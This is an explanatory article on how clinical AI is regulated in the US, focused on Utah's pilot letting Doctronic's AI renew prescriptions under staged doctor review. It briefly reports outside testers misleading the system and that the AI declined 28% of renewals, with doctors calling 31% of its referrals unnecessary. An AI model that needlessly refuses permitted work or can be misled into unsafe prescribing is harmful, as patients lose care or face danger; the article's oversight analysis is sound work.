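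In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI mainly as a device. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, according to *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025). Device review concentrates on whether a product does its intended job. This works well for a program that only looks for fractures, because a test on X-rays covers nearly everything it does, but less well for a language model that can attempt almost any medical task.

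Bressman and colleagues therefore propose licensing clinical AI more like a doctor. According to Penn LDI's summary, *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a system could start with a restricted licence, which regulators could suspend or revoke. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for riskier work, while the developer would become liable as the system gained more independence. Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have since endorsed the approach, Penn LDI reports, especially for systems that plan and carry out tasks without supervision. Such a licence could easily include an exam on the basics, as a doctor's does.

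Other proposals rely less on exams. ALEC, which drafts bills for state legislators, has a model law called the *Clinical AI Services Act* that would license the companies that run clinical AI. Utah's slides outline a possible licence in which the FDA evaluates a system's training and the state then monitors a "digital residency", but they don't mention an exam between the two. The Healthy Technology Act, which Congress was considering when Bressman and colleagues wrote, would let AI prescribe without a person's approval.

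State medical boards have little guidance to follow. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards said in June that its guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians. The federation had written no rules for AI that acts alone.

### Utah's prescription pilot

State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements for Doctronic, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's pilot at first covered 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

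To support its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company describes renewals as routine, lower-risk work, so it was using success at a harder task as evidence that its system could do a simpler one. That inference would be reasonable for a doctor but is much less safe for an AI system, which may be able to diagnose a sore throat without being able to tell whether two ramipril prescriptions are duplicates.

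The agreement relies on doctors' reviews as well as that inference. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review each renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals every month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't set the scores required to move to the next phase.

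Even 250 error-free reviews would show only that the failure rate is below about 1.2%, and they would average little more than one patient per drug. The agreement's text requires only 250 patients in total. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reports a stricter rule of 250 reviews for each class of drug, which would mean at least 2,250 reviews because the agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes.

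The first phase has lasted longer than those numbers might suggest. Doctors were still approving every renewal in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor didn't approve one, a second doctor reviewed it. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

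Neither doctor approved the remaining 3%, which is three times the 1% limit in the example gate, although a doctor who wants more information hasn't necessarily found an error. The method also favours the AI, because a second doctor looked only at the cases where the first had doubts, so second opinions could raise the score but never lower it. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about asthma, a request for propranolol could have looked safe.

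The system also seems to be cautious. It didn't recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and doctors thought 31% of the clinical referrals they reviewed were unnecessary. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. This would save doctors time but could let through more unsafe renewals, so the company should repeat any safety tests after the change.

Doctors' organisations have objected to the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the state to suspend the pilot at once. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that doctors review every renewal in the first phase. The office can also change or cancel the pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the licensing board with concerns about the pilot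 and urged it to push for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, no one had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Outside testers found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to mislead the system, and the state has since commissioned an independent evaluation. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered making access to patients' health records a condition of the pilot, and the state's later slides mention improved requirements for records. The experiment has grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

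Utah's reviews do cover some prerequisites. Under the agreement, doctors assess how well the AI takes a medication history and screens for interactions. But they can assess these skills only in the cases patients bring. If one request in 500 involves a dangerous combination such as sildenafil and a nitrate, there is about a 61% chance that none of the first 250 requests will. A test before launch could include that combination hundreds of times.
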